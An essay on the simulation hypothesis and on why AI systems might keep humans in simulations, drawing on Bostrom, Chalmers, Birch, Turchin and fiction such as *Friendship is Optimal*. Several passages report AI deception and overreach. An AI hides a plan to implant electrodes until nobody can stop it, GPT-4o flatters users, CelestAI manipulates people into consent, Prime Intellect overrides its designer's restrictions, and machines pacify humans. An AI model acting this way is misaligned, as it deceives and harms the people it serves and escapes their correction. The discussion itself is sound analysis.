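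A simulated person can be a suman only if they never stubbed their toe in this way. So few people have had that experience that if more than 90 per cent of people are simulated, more than 85 per cent are sumans. Rat doesn't know whether she is simulated, so she doesn't know whether she is a suman either. If she applied the indifference principle to both properties, she would be over 90 per cent confident that she is simulated and over 85 per cent confident that she is a suman. She would then have to be at least 75 per cent confident that she is both, and therefore that she never stubbed her toe in this way, although she knows that she did.

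The example shows that the principle can't apply to every property a person is unsure about, but the principle could still hold for simulations. A similar contradiction arises in the DNA case if we define a property that combines carrying the sequence with not having stubbed your toe, yet 60 per cent is still the right answer about the DNA.

Bostrom accepts one remedy, which is to apply the principle before people take their personal evidence into account. The remaining question is whether that evidence favours being human or being simulated. Weatherson points out that someone can have no reason to think an experience is more common among humans without having a reason to think it is equally common among humans and simulated people. He concludes that Rat may stay very confident that she is human without being irrational, even if she knows that most people like her are simulated.

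He also suggests that simulated people have different evidence from ours. Some philosophers hold that what you see is part of your evidence. If so, someone who sees a real dagger has evidence that a person in a simulation lacks, even if the two experiences feel exactly alike. In another version, if your evidence includes the fact that light is striking your eyes, you can't be a simulated person, because simulated people have no eyes.

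Bostrom (2005), in *The simulation argument*, replied to both the invented properties and this view of evidence. Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, answers more vividly with a series of examples. Suppose a reliable authority tells you that half the people in the world, selected at random, have just unknowingly taken a drug that makes them hallucinate ordinary surroundings. You seem to see a cat. Even if you didn't take the drug and the cat is real, you should be only 50 per cent confident that it is there.

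Next, Chalmers supposes that 90 per cent of the zebras on show in zoos are perfect holograms, and that you know this. If you visit a zoo and happen to see a real zebra, you should still be 90 per cent confident that it is a hologram. He then supposes that every zoo zebra is a hologram in nine countries out of ten, and finally that every table is simulated in nine worlds out of ten. He thinks the answer stays at 90 per cent in each case. He mentions one philosopher, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, whose view might allow you to go on knowing that the zebra is real, but even she would call it unreasonable for you to believe it.

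Chalmers is right that good evidence about the proportion can outweigh the evidence of your eyes. The eye argument is also weak against the scenario where machines keep humans, because those humans do have eyes, even if an implant supplies the pictures. But in each of his examples you already know the proportion, whereas we have to estimate what fraction of people live in simulations from science we learned in this world.

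Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, argues that Bostrom needs us to have good evidence about the physical limits of computing, since otherwise we couldn't say that posthuman civilisations would be able to run so many simulations. Bostrom also needs us to lack good evidence that we have real human hands, because with that evidence we would know that we weren't simulated, and the indifference principle wouldn't apply. Yet we seem to know at least as much about our hands as about computers that nobody has built.

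Bostrom answers that at least one of his three propositions holds whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are not, our evidence about computing is reliable and the argument works as stated. If we are, the third proposition is true.

Birch replies that living in a simulation wouldn't show that most people do, since our simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate a single person. In his modified version of the DNA example, someone tells you that 60 per cent of people carry the sequence, but the figure is guaranteed to be true only if you don't carry it. If you do, the real share could be far higher or lower, so it isn't clear that you should be at least 60 per cent confident that you carry it.

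A simulated person also couldn't learn much about the real computer by studying the computers around them. Birch notes that the simulators could make one observer believe in powerful computers without simulating any of them, so the real computer need not be as powerful as the ones that observer believes in.

He allows one exception, which is that if you knew a brain in a vat somewhere had exactly your experiences, you could trust your science and still wonder which of the two you were. Simulated people generally wouldn't be such perfect copies of unsimulated ones.

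Birch's objection is weaker for ancestor simulations than for other kinds. Historians who want to reproduce their own past have a reason to copy its physics, and their simulated people would then learn roughly the right facts about computing. Birch sees no reason to count on simulators copying their physics accurately, but they are more likely to do so in a historical reconstruction than in a world built for pleasure, whose physics could be whatever the inhabitants enjoy. A human kept in such a world would have no good way to estimate K, because the population and energy supply outside might be nothing like those inside.

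Bostrom's argument gives a reason not to dismiss the simulation hypothesis, but it doesn't establish how probable the hypothesis is. The claim that we are humans kept in a pleasant simulation has much weaker support. Kept humans can't be copied as easily as simulated minds, suffering makes s small, and kept humans couldn't check the numbers used in the count.

### Popular claims

Public figures often express far more confidence than Bostrom does. At a conference in 2016, Elon Musk put the chance that we live in base reality at one in billions. He noted that video games had gone from the two rectangles and a dot of *Pong* in the 1970s to detailed three-dimensional worlds where millions of people played together forty years later. He argued that if games keep improving at any rate, they will eventually look exactly like reality, and there will be billions of machines to play them on. Current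 Affairs' *Unfortunately We Are Not Living in a "Simulation"* (2022) reports a similar view, that we are almost certainly in a simulation.

Better graphics only show that a game could look real to a player. They don't show that its characters are conscious, which the simulation argument depends on. If only players have minds, the games can't contain more minds than there are players outside. Musk's odds also require near certainty that civilisations survive and want to run simulations, and Bostrom's first two propositions leave both open.

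In an interview broadcast on 1 December 2026 and published in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk said that our senses are only electrical signals in nerves, so we are already like brains in vats. Brains would also depend on these signals in base reality, so this isn't evidence for or against a simulation. Musk also speculated that dark matter could be a bug in the program. It is a poor candidate because astronomers infer it from the rotation of galaxies, the bending of light and the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and these methods agree well on how much there is.

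Rizwan Virk, a video game designer, also argues from quantum mechanics, in which some properties of a particle have no definite value until somebody measures them. He compares this to a game that draws only what a player is looking at. In one version of his idea, we are players who have taken on characters and forgotten our lives outside, which resembles the reply about chosen hardship. The comparison with games would be evidence only if unsimulated worlds were less likely than simulated ones to have quantum mechanics, and we have no unsimulated world to compare with ours.

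The physicists Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage have proposed a more exact test. If a computer calculates space on a grid, the most energetic cosmic rays might arrive unevenly from different directions. Bostrom doubts that advanced simulators would use such a crude method. He is equally sceptical of people who report glitches, such as the person who wrote to him about flickering pixels in a bathroom mirror. Hallucinations and faulty memories would produce such reports whether or not we were simulated, and capable simulators could hide a real glitch. They could also show us that we are in a simulation by opening a window in front of us with a message. The philosopher Preston Greene has argued that we shouldn't run such tests, since simulators who wanted an undisturbed history might shut down a world whose inhabitants had learned it was simulated.

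Roman Yampolskiy, who proposed personal universes, told the podcaster Steven Bartlett in 2025 that he was close to certain we are in a simulation. He promised to run billions of simulations of their conversation once the technology became cheap, which he said meant that he and Bartlett were probably in one of them. The promise increases the number of simulated people only if a Yampolskiy outside any simulation makes it, lives to keep it, and produces conscious copies. His confidence therefore depends on the same uncertain premises as Bostrom's argument.

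Felton (2026) reports in *Prominent people have more reason to believe we live in a simulation* that Bostrom thinks people such as Musk and Donald Trump may have a further reason to believe they are in one. Simulators might be more interested in world-famous people than in others. If some simulations contained only a few conscious people, celebrities would then make up a disproportionate share of all conscious lives. This would give a celebrity who is astonished to be so famous an explanation. Bostrom calls this kind of reasoning murky, and it gives people who aren't famous no further reason to believe they are in a simulation.

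Current Affairs calls the simulation hypothesis a dangerous new religious belief that gives people an excuse to abandon the physical world and live online. Bostrom, by contrast, recommends that people behave much as they would otherwise, including brushing their teeth and being kind to others, because we know almost nothing about what simulators would want.

Michael Marshall, who edits the British magazine The Skeptic, rejects the hypothesis in its October 2026 article *Our universe is not just a computer simulation*, which is aimed at the billionaires of Big Tech. He introduces it through Plato's cave and Descartes's demon, as a thought experiment about how we know that our world is real. That fits Musk's remark about brains in vats, which gives no reason to think that anyone is deceiving us. But Bostrom assumes that science is broadly right about the world and then asks what future computers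 could do, so an answer to Descartes wouldn't refute him. A critic would have to reject one of his premises, as Weatherson and Birch do.

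## What the machines might gain: energy, computation, study and control

Keeping people in a simulation would take energy and hardware for as long as they lived. Benevolent machines might provide these for the people's sake. Machines with other goals would want something in return, and writers have suggested energy, computing power, knowledge, entertainment and safety from human interference. Such a benefit explains the whole scenario only if it gives the machines a reason both to simulate a world and to make it pleasant. The benefit must also depend on biological humans if it is to explain pods like those in *The Matrix*.

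### Energy

Morpheus, the rebel leader in *The Matrix*, tells Neo that the machines farm people for power. He claims that a human body generates more electricity than a 120-volt battery, as well as 25,000 BTUs of heat (speech reproduced in Library of Social Science's *The Matrix (1999)*). Volts don't measure energy or power, so the first claim doesn't show how much electricity a body could supply. A BTU, or British thermal unit, is about 1,055 joules of energy, but Morpheus doesn't say how long a body takes to produce 25,000 of them.

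A diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day contains about 8.4 million joules. A person lying in a pod turns nearly all of it into heat, at an average of 97 watts. At that rate, producing 25,000 BTUs would take a little over three days. Wheeler (2017), in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, cites 6,000 to 10,000 BTUs a day, or about 73 to 122 watts, which is consistent with the calculation from food.

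Only a small part of this heat could become electricity. An engine that runs on heat needs somewhere colder to release it, and the largest share it can turn into work is

1 − T_cold / T_hot

with both temperatures in kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero. For a body at 37°C in a room at 20°C, that is 1 − 293/310, or about 5.5 per cent. The machines would get at most 5.3 watts per person, about enough for one LED bulb. Skin is cooler than 37°C and real generators fall short of the limit, so they would actually get less. A colder planet would help, and the film's sky is dark, but even at −50°C the limit is only 27 watts.

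Growing the food takes far more energy, about 700 watts per person in sunlight and 10,000 under lamps. If the machines already had the food, they could burn each person's share in a power station that was 40 per cent efficient and get 39 watts, seven times what they would get by feeding it to the person. Morpheus also says that the machines liquefy the dead and feed them to the living. A body contains roughly 130,000 kilocalories, enough to feed another person for about nine weeks.

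According to Morpheus, the machines also have "a form of fusion", in which case the humans only use up power that the machines could have kept. Bostrom calls the battery idea "daft". Even machines that wanted body heat wouldn't need a simulation, because an unconscious body is warm too. Wheeler suggests that cows would be a better choice, since they live on plants and don't rebel.

Wheeler also offers an explanation in which the low yield doesn't matter. In the third film, a program explains that the machines delete any program without a purpose. Wheeler supposes that the same law covered the defeated humans. In this theory, some machines feared the humans and others were fond of them, so killing them all could have started a civil war. Calling people a power source gave them a legal purpose, and the simulation kept them locked up without their knowing it. This is a fan's theory about a fictional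 society, but inefficient arrangements do survive as compromises in real ones. If Wheeler is right, the energy is a pretext, and the machines gain control over the humans and peace among themselves.

### Human brains as processors

According to a popular story, the Wachowskis first wrote the humans as processors, and the studio changed them to batteries because it thought audiences would be confused. The entertainment website Game Rant reports that the Wachowskis have said they planned a neural network made of people, but it doesn't cite an interview, and it attributes the studio's part to rumour. Wheeler, too, mentions only "persistent rumors". Aeonite's *I Know Kung Fu* quotes at length from a draft of the script dated 8 April 1996, but none of the quoted scenes explains what the machines use the humans for.

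In Neil Gaiman's short story "Goliath", humans do give the machines processing power, as well as memory, according to Matrix Resolutions' *Matrix Comics*. The Independent's *Fragile Things, by Neil Gaiman* says the film's online publicity campaign commissioned the story before the release. The blog post *Neil Gaiman's "Goliath"* says Gaiman had read the script, so he may have found the idea there or invented it to repair the battery explanation. His story is the best-documented source for the idea until somebody produces a draft or an interview that contains it.

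Dan Simmons had used a similar idea nearly a decade earlier in his novel *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990). In it, an AI civilisation called the TechnoCore gives humanity portals for instant travel between planets and secretly uses the travellers' brains for its own computing as they pass through. The travellers live on real planets, so the machines get their computing without simulating anything.

The best argument for using brains is that they need little power. On Carlsmith's estimate, a brain does on 20 watts what a chip does on 1,000. But keeping a whole person in a pod takes about 2,100 watts, twice as much as the chip. If a brain does the work of ten chips, however, the person uses about a fifth of the power those chips would, so energy alone doesn't rule the idea out.

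The comparison assumes that the machines want the brain's usual tasks done, such as recognising faces and keeping a body balanced. A brain is very poor at most other work. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip's clock ticks more than a billion times. Most people need several seconds to multiply two two-digit numbers, while a chip could do hundreds of trillions of multiplications a second.

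Giving a brain different work would also be hard. A computer can load a new program, but a brain's abilities depend on the strengths of its connections, which no implant can reset. The brain has no large idle part that the machines could use, and the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains is a myth. Someone walking through a simulated city is already using their brain to see, walk and think. If the machines took over part of the visual cortex, that person would presumably lose part of their sight.

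The machines could avoid these problems by disguising the work as ordinary jobs inside the simulation, so that an engineer in the simulated city unknowingly designs a real bridge. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) consider whether an AI system might simulate humans to solve scientific problems, and they doubt it would be effective. A superintelligence could do the work better itself. A weaker system could get human answers without simulating anything, as AI companies do now when they pay people to label images and grade chatbots' replies.

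If neurons did turn out to be useful hardware, machines could grow them without growing people. In 2022 researchers at the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 neurons in a dish had learned to play a simple version of *Pong*. These neurons need warmth and nutrients, but not a simulated city to live in.

### Research

Simulating people makes much more sense if the machines want to learn something from them. A computer can run the twentieth century a thousand times and change one event each time, which is impossible with a biological population. Bostrom's historians would want such reruns to answer their questions about Napoleon. Turchin and colleagues add many more purposes for simulations, and for some they estimate how many an advanced civilisation would need.

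| Purpose | Estimated number of simulations |
|---|---|
| Confining the first human-level AI in a virtual world | Ten to thousands |
| Helping an early AI outwit its owners by simulating them | Ten to thousands |
| Working out human values by simulating people | A few |
| Studying how AI began and testing possible AI systems | Perhaps trillions |
| Producing training data for new AI systems | Probably not very many |
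| Resurrecting people who have died | Possibly one |

They also expect many simulations of other possible civilisations. Anyone who wonders why no aliens have visited could use these simulations to estimate how often civilisations arise and how often they destroy themselves. Our own simulators, if we have any, might therefore be aliens or alien machines with no connection to our future.

The figure of trillions comes from a scheme for discouraging hostile AI systems. Suppose a newly built AI system is deciding whether to attack its makers. If later civilisations run 999 simulations of this moment for every real one, the system should conclude that it has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in the real world. It might then behave well in case the simulators are watching and would punish it. The simulators would need an enormous number of runs to create this doubt in every possible hostile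 system.

In these worlds the AI system is the subject of the experiment, and the people are part of its surroundings. They have to convince the AI but may not need to be conscious. In 2025 Anthropic tested sixteen AI models by giving them access to email at fictional companies whose employees existed only as text. A superintelligent subject would be harder to fool, so the simulators might have to simulate whole human minds, but they still wouldn't need to keep human bodies in pods.

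Turchin and colleagues conclude that if we are in a simulation, it probably uses relatively little computing power, centres on a few observers and is set near the arrival of advanced AI. Its purpose would be science, entertainment or perhaps resurrection. They expect a simulation of AI's origin to end soon after the AI appears, because it would start running its own simulations and the computing power required would rise sharply. That would leave our world tens to hundreds of years.

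They call this ranking very tentative, and it rests on guesses about what unknown civilisations would want. The trillions, for example, count only if somebody adopts the scheme against hostile AI systems. Bostrom suggests that advanced civilisations might run no simulations of the past, because they would have little left to learn or their ethics would forbid it. Turchin and colleagues answer that if kind civilisations abstain, indifferent or cruel ones will run the simulations that remain. If they are right, a simulated person has even less reason to expect a pleasant world.

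White (2015), in *Simulation, self-extinction, and philosophy in the service of human civilization*, argues that civilisations like ours probably need psychologically realistic simulations of whole societies to avoid destroying themselves. He cites flight simulators, which teach people to fly real aircraft. A government could similarly test a policy on simulated citizens before imposing it on real ones. A simulation meant to teach its builders how to prevent wars would have to allow wars to start. White stresses that the researchers would not want to deceive anybody. They might still have to keep the citizens from knowing they are simulated, because people who know they are in an experiment often behave differently.

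Machines might keep some biological humans as a source of data. Turchin and colleagues suggest that future AI systems, if they still learn from examples, could get them from simulated worlds. But living people would be a better source for questions about real people, because researchers can't trust a simulated brain until they have compared it with a living one. The machines wouldn't need billions of people, since pollsters can estimate a whole country's opinion to within about three percentage points by asking a thousand. The machines could also watch these people in ordinary towns.

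Researchers would want a pleasant world mainly if they were studying comfort. In 1968, for example, John Calhoun of the US National Institute of Mental Health put four pairs of mice into an enclosure with plenty of food and water and no predators. Their numbers rose to about 2,200, but then they stopped breeding, and by 1973 the colony had died out. Machines studying humans in the same way might build something close to the pleasant simulation for as long as the experiment lasted. Most other research would need a world with illness, war and boredom, much like ours.

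### Entertainment

In *How To Live In A Simulation* (Hanson, 2001), the economist Robin Hanson infers from the reasons people make simulations now that perhaps the great majority of simulations of the past will exist to entertain. His example is a party at the turn of the millennium, which a future customer attends in the role of a famous film actor. The program might simulate only one night and one building. If the customer went for a walk, it might erase the other guests and simulate the people in the street instead.

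Hanson argues that if you might be in such a simulation, then other things being equal you should live more for today, because your world may end soon. You should also care less about distant people, because the program may not simulate them in any detail. For example, there may be no poor people in Ethiopia for you to help. He also advises being entertaining, taking part in important events, and keeping any famous people near you happy, since one of them may be the customer. Finally, you should behave in ways the simulators would praise, in case they hand out rewards and punishments.

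This advice makes little practical difference unless a simulation is quite likely. If you think there is a 20 per cent chance that you are in one, and that half of such simulations would end before you retire, your pension is still worth 90 per cent of what it would otherwise be, which gives you little reason to stop saving. Caring less about distant people is the most dangerous part of the advice, because if the world is real, so are the people you neglect. Some of the recommendations also conflict. Hanson favours being close to important events, but he warns that the simulation might end soon after one.

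Turchin and colleagues object that most people's lives are probably too boring to make an interesting game. People with dull lives could be background characters run by simple programs, which Hanson imagines mumbling "peas and carrots" as film extras supposedly once did. But if those programs aren't conscious, a conscious person with a dull life has some evidence against being in a simulation of that kind.

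Even if machines built worlds for entertainment, they would be trying to please the audience rather than the inhabitants. Hanson's suggestions for holding the simulators' interest include being violent, pathetic or a martyr, and a world full of such people would be a bad place to live. He also reasons from human tastes, but an AI system might never get bored. His argument therefore applies better to worlds that AI systems run for human customers than to worlds they might run for themselves.

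### Control

In the same speech, Morpheus says the purpose of the Matrix is "control". The machines use people as batteries, and the dream world keeps those people from resisting. Machines that didn't need people for energy could still want to control them this way, because contented people are less likely to attack power stations.

Human rulers have tried something similar. Around AD 100 the Roman poet Juvenal complained that the people, who had once handed out military commands, now longed only for bread and circuses. The emperors gave free grain to some 200,000 citizens of Rome and paid for games to amuse them, while also keeping an army.

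To pacify people with a simulation, machines would first have to get them into it. Eight billion brain operations at $10,000 each would cost $80 trillion, roughly two-thirds of the world's annual output. A machine economy might be able to afford that, but many people would fight to avoid the operation. If the machines could overpower them all, people would pose little threat, and the machines would have little need for the simulation. Volunteers would be easier to bring in, and each would be one fewer possible saboteur. A more pleasant simulation would attract more of them.

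Keeping people away from the machinery would probably take less energy than simulating a world for them. The energy needed for a simulation grows with the number of people inside, while the energy needed for fences and guards grows with the number of sites to protect. The world has roughly 12,000 data centres. Suppose the machines posted a hundred robots at each of them and at a hundred times as many other sites, and that each robot drew 1,000 watts. The robots would use about 120 gigawatts in total, whereas generating images for eight billion people would take 8,000 gigawatts at one chip each. The excluded people would still use about 2,400 watts each at today's average, compared with 2,100 in a pod. Across eight billion people, that difference is 2,400 gigawatts, still much less than the images alone would take.

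Persuasion would use even less power than guards. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a typical ChatGPT query uses about 0.3 watt-hours. At that rate, a hundred messages a day would average a little over one watt per person, about an eight-hundredth of the power for images. Some evidence suggests that persuasion could work. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 per cent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. That chatbot was arguing for the truth, though, and it might be harder to persuade people to accept machine rule. Many would also remain unconvinced, and a few determined people are enough to wreck a substation.

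A simulation is more reliable, because a person in a pod can't reach a substation whatever they believe. That security comes from the pod, so if nobody can wake up, an unhappy prisoner is as harmless as a happy one. Permanent sedation would have the same effect, and the machines wouldn't need to generate a simulated world. A pleasant simulation helps if people can leave, or if rebels can come and fetch them, because contented people are less likely to go. It might only need to be pleasant enough to make them stay, like the ordinary city the machines settled for in *The Matrix*.

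Machines that cared only about their own safety could kill everyone instead. Control therefore explains a pleasant simulation only if the machines also have some reason to spare humans, as Wheeler's divided machine society does. If they have one, control is the most plausible of these motives, because the machines would benefit directly from people's contentment.

| Purpose | What the machines get | Does it need biological humans? | Does it need a simulation? | Does it need a pleasant one? |
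|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | About 5 watts per person at most, less than the food costs | No, any warm animal would do | No | No |
| Computation | Slow processing that is hard to redirect | Only their neurons | No | No |
| History and alternative pasts | Knowledge of what happened and what could have happened | No | Yes | No |
| The origin of AI and tests of AI systems | Knowledge of how AI systems behave | No | Yes | No |
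| Human behaviour as data | Training data and findings about people | Some, to check the results | Only for experiments that ordinary life can't provide | Only to study comfort |
| Entertainment | Stories and games | No | Usually | No, it has to please the audience |
| Control | A population that doesn't interfere | Yes | No, guards or persuasion might be enough | Only if people can refuse or leave |

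## Simulations meant to benefit the humans

AI systems might also keep people in a simulation for the people's own sake. The simulation's design would depend on what the systems counted as a benefit. They could try to make people feel good, give them what they want, or give them what is good for them.

Suppose a man wishes he could play the piano. An AI that aimed only at good feelings could give him the pleasure that follows a great concert without simulating a piano or any other environment. An AI that aimed to give him what he wanted would let him play brilliantly as soon as he asked, which requires a simulated world that changes at his request. An AI that aimed at his good might decide that he would gain more from learning, and give him a strict teacher and ten years of scales. That may require a world where he doesn't always get what he asks for.

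### "Make us happy"

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. The programmer has to turn that aim into a utility function, which scores every possible outcome. The danger is perverse instantiation, in which the AI satisfies its goal as written but in a way the programmer would reject.

The philosopher John Danaher discusses Bostrom's examples in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. An AI told to make people happy might put electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres and stimulate them continuously.

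This might happen without warning. In an extract published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can only do that by giving helpful answers, being charming and earning money. Once it is capable enough, implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain works better, and the AI hides this plan until nobody can stop it.

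Bostrom argues that an AI could know what its programmers meant without having the goal of doing it. Today's chatbots can explain why brain electrodes are a bad answer, but on his argument that understanding wouldn't be enough to make an AI avoid them. Systems that people train on approval provide mild evidence for this worry. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, and explained that it had put too much weight on their short-term feedback. The update had made the model better at winning approval but worse at helping. Flattery is far less drastic than brain surgery, but both can result from the same kind of gap between a goal and the way it is measured.

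A rich simulated world is a less crude answer to "make us happy" than permanent, electrically induced ecstasy, because it produces happiness in the usual way, through things that seem to happen. People inside can fall in love, finish a novel or beat a rival at chess, and feel pleased as a result. A simulated world also fits more meanings of "happy". If the word means being satisfied with one's life as a whole, someone in permanent ecstasy may be unable to make that judgment.

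But an AI whose only goal was human pleasure would have no reason to build a simulated world. By the earlier energy estimates, it could keep almost twice as many people in bliss without one. It would build one only if its goal included something besides pleasure, or if its programmers had ruled out using the electrodes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who worked on these questions before Bostrom's book, argues that humans value many things besides pleasure, including friendship, discovery, freedom and variety, and that no short formula covers them all. He also argues that leaving out just one can ruin the result. In a passage that Danaher quotes, he compares a goal system that is 90 per cent right to a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct. His example is an alien species that shares nearly all our values but hardly ever gets bored. It might use most of its computing power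 to replay a single perfect experience with slightly different pixel colours.

The argument favours a rich world over electrodes, but a rich world can also fail in more ways. An AI that understood everything about people except boredom could make them repeat one superb day forever. How fragile values are is harder to settle. Losing boredom would be a catastrophe, but a paradise without jazz would still be worth having. Yudkowsky's comparison to a phone number, where one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, fits some values much better than others, and nobody has a list of which ones it fits.

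### Prime Intellect

In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Williams gives a computer a goal that sounds safe. Its designer, Lawrence, builds the computer around Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The computer may not harm a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey people unless that conflicts with the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

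The trouble begins when Prime Intellect works out some new physics and learns to move matter at will. The ban on harm through inaction requires little of a computer that can only talk, but once the computer can reach any hospital bed, every death it fails to prevent is a violation. Lawrence hurriedly types in restrictions. The system accepts rules against altering people without their permission and against reading their minds. It rejects a third rule, against manipulating their surroundings without permission, because that conflicts with its duty to save them. Lawrence could still try to cut the power, but he can't bring himself to.

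Prime Intellect begins by saving the dying. According to TV Tropes' page on *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, it then designs planets for people who don't want to share land. Finally, it replaces the physical universe with a more compact record of the features that matter to humans. Everyone now lives in this "Cyberspace", where nobody can die for good and nearly any request is granted. Prime Intellect put people there because the First Law requires it to protect them, and it grants their requests because the Second Law requires it to obey them.

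Lawrence's definition of "human" left out animals and aliens. About four hundred other worlds have life, and Prime Intellect stores their inhabitants in an inactive state because it judges that they might one day threaten people.

The other failure is, again, direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. Prime Intellect is not allowed to work out which neurons do what, but if a person says "stimulate this neuron", it has to obey. Some people find their pleasure centres by trial and error, turn everything up, and never do anything else. An AI that gives people whatever they want will give them nothing but bliss if that is what they ask for.

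After almost six hundred years, Caroline uses these people to bring the system down. Prime Intellect decides whether to act by computing a ratio:

action potential = harm from acting / harm from not acting

It must act when the ratio falls below 1. The ratio for undoing the simulation is 4.6 when she begins. She argues that people who choose permanent pleasure are no longer human, that none of them ever comes back, and that everybody will end up the same way given endless time. She concludes that the simulation will destroy more people than it saved. As she talks, the ratio falls to 1.12. Lawrence says he agrees, which lowers it to 1.002. He then asks Prime Intellect to stimulate his pleasure centre, and the ratio drops to 0.999 and the system collapses.

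Caroline's argument depends on how the temptation changes over time. If each year every person has a one in 10,000 chance of giving in, half will have done so after about 6,900 years, and eventually all of them will. But if the chance starts at one in 1,000 a year and halves every century, as people get used to resisting, about 82 per cent never give in, even if they live forever. She also needs Prime Intellect to accept that someone in permanent bliss is as good as dead, which depends on whether happiness is all that matters.

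### A world that is good for people

Caroline and Lawrence wake up young and naked on an empty Earth, where they have to find food and eventually die. Williams, in *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, suggests that Prime Intellect might still be running, and that this hard new life might be its latest attempt to keep humans happy in the long run rather than an escape. It would have chosen this life because it had learned that what people ask for is a poor guide to what they need.

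Williams thinks the original design failed because its goals referred only to people's immediate desires. He also thinks lasting happiness requires change. He had known card counters so good at blackjack that they were bored while thousands of dollars changed hands. They found winning their first million an adventure and the second a grind. Someone who lives forever would run out of ways to grow, so Williams proposes that a stable paradise would need some "un-growth", such as gradual forgetting or a periodic reset. People would dislike this, but he thinks they might have to accept it in return for practically endless pleasure.

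An AI with this goal might therefore build something much less comfortable than Cyberspace, with real work and real losses. But somebody has to decide what is good for people, and a machine with the wrong answer would overrule every complaint. In *What If Instead of Making Paperclips We Asked an AI Super-Intelligence*, the novelist Béchard describes one such answer from his novel *We Are Dreams in the Eternal Machine*. The AI in the novel treats protecting people as its highest duty and, since human beings are the greatest danger to one another, separates them forever. Each person wakes up alone in a room, and the AI makes them a reality out of their desires.

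Béchard considers this kind of rigid obedience to human values much more likely than an AI that turns the universe into paperclips, Bostrom's best-known example of a goal gone wrong. A friend asked where to sign up when Béchard described the idea to him or her.

### *Friendship is Optimal*

Readers had the same reaction to *Friendship is Optimal* (2012), which its author meant as a warning. The story, by a writer who uses the name Iceman, is fan fiction set in the world of the cartoon *My Little Pony*. According to its page on the storytelling wiki TV Tropes, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game, and Hanna, who runs the studio and is a leading AI researcher, builds an AI called CelestAI to manage it. CelestAI's goal is to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies.

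This is a better goal than making people happy, because it covers whatever each person cares about. In one scene CelestAI destroys a rival AI that was about to release a plague to twist every face into something like a smile, so Iceman had evidently considered how a cruder goal could go wrong.

CelestAI starts by studying its players. It can satisfy their values more fully if it controls everything they experience, so it invents a way to copy their brains into the game. The process destroys the original body. Hanna's rules forbid it to copy anyone who hasn't agreed, but they allow it to manipulate people into agreeing. As more people leave, the outside world runs short of workers and life there gets worse, which gives those who remain another reason to go. A few decades later, the last human on Earth dies, still refusing to be copied. CelestAI then turns the planet into computing hardware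 and sets out to do the same to the rest of the universe.

Life inside is good by most measures. Everybody is healthy, dying leads only to a hospital visit and some pain, and each inhabitant has neighbours who suit them. Some things still take effort. A student called David has to learn magic from the beginning, almost certainly because he values working things out for himself. CelestAI can also let people die permanently if they ask and it believes doing so would satisfy their values.

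Lars, a businessman who thinks ponies are girly, has a miserable first month. CelestAI could have altered his mind to make him enjoy being a pony, but only with his permission, which he would have refused. So it let the month go badly until he asked for the change. The episode shows a weakness in any goal of satisfying people's wants. An AI that can influence those wants can meet the goal by giving people wants that are easier to satisfy.

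The essay *Varieties of Doom* describes the story as nominally horror, but says it mainly makes readers long for "pony heaven". TV Tropes also says that readers sometimes miss the warning because the place looks like a utopia. *Friendship is Optimal*, a post on the forum for a science fiction setting called the Eldraeverse, describes the humans as absurdly lucky compared with most people who experiment with godlike machines, but calls for much tighter rules on consent and some ethical constraints.

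Much of this disagreement comes from comparing the story with different things. Readers who expect a badly designed AI to kill everyone see billions of survivors living as they like, while those who compare it with an ordinary human future see the end of the species and a machine that nobody can correct. Their judgment also depends on whom they count. The ending is close to a utopia for the ponies, but CelestAI spares only the aliens that happen to fit its definition of a human and exterminates the rest, using them as raw material. As in Williams's novel, the worst damage happens outside the simulation, where the people inside won't see it.

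The story is also a counterexample to the strictest version of Yudkowsky's argument. Few people would choose the silly restriction to "friendship and ponies", yet much of what they value survives it. An error in the definition of "human" did the most harm.

Iceman has since retracted the story as a forecast, according to *Varieties of Doom*. His reasons are that large language models work nothing like CelestAI, learn human values from text, and don't have utility functions of the kind Yudkowsky's theories predicted. The essay calls the retraction premature. If Iceman is right, a typing error in a goal is less likely to doom everyone. His point is less reassuring about an AI that understands people well and is good at persuading them, since those abilities gave CelestAI its power over Lars.

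### One universe per person

CelestAI gives people worlds fitted to their tastes, and Yampolskiy seriously proposes something similar as a way to make AI systems serve people who disagree. He divides value alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people value, into three parts: learning what each person values, combining those values in a way everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. His proposal addresses the second part. He assumes that a present or future method will solve the first, and he leaves aside how a computer would represent the values. He acknowledges that these assumptions let him avoid dealing with perverse instantiation.

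Combining values is hard even when everyone is honest and reasonable. Suppose three people must share one world, and each ranks three kinds.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Village | City | Forest |
| Ben | City | Forest | Village |
| Chloe | Forest | Village | City |

Two of the three prefer the village to the city, two prefer the city to the forest, and two prefer the forest to the village. So whichever one the AI builds, a majority would prefer one of the others.

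The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a rule has to turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. If everybody prefers one option to another, the group must too, and its ranking of any two options may depend only on how people rank those two. Any rule that meets these conditions makes one person a dictator, whose preferences always win.

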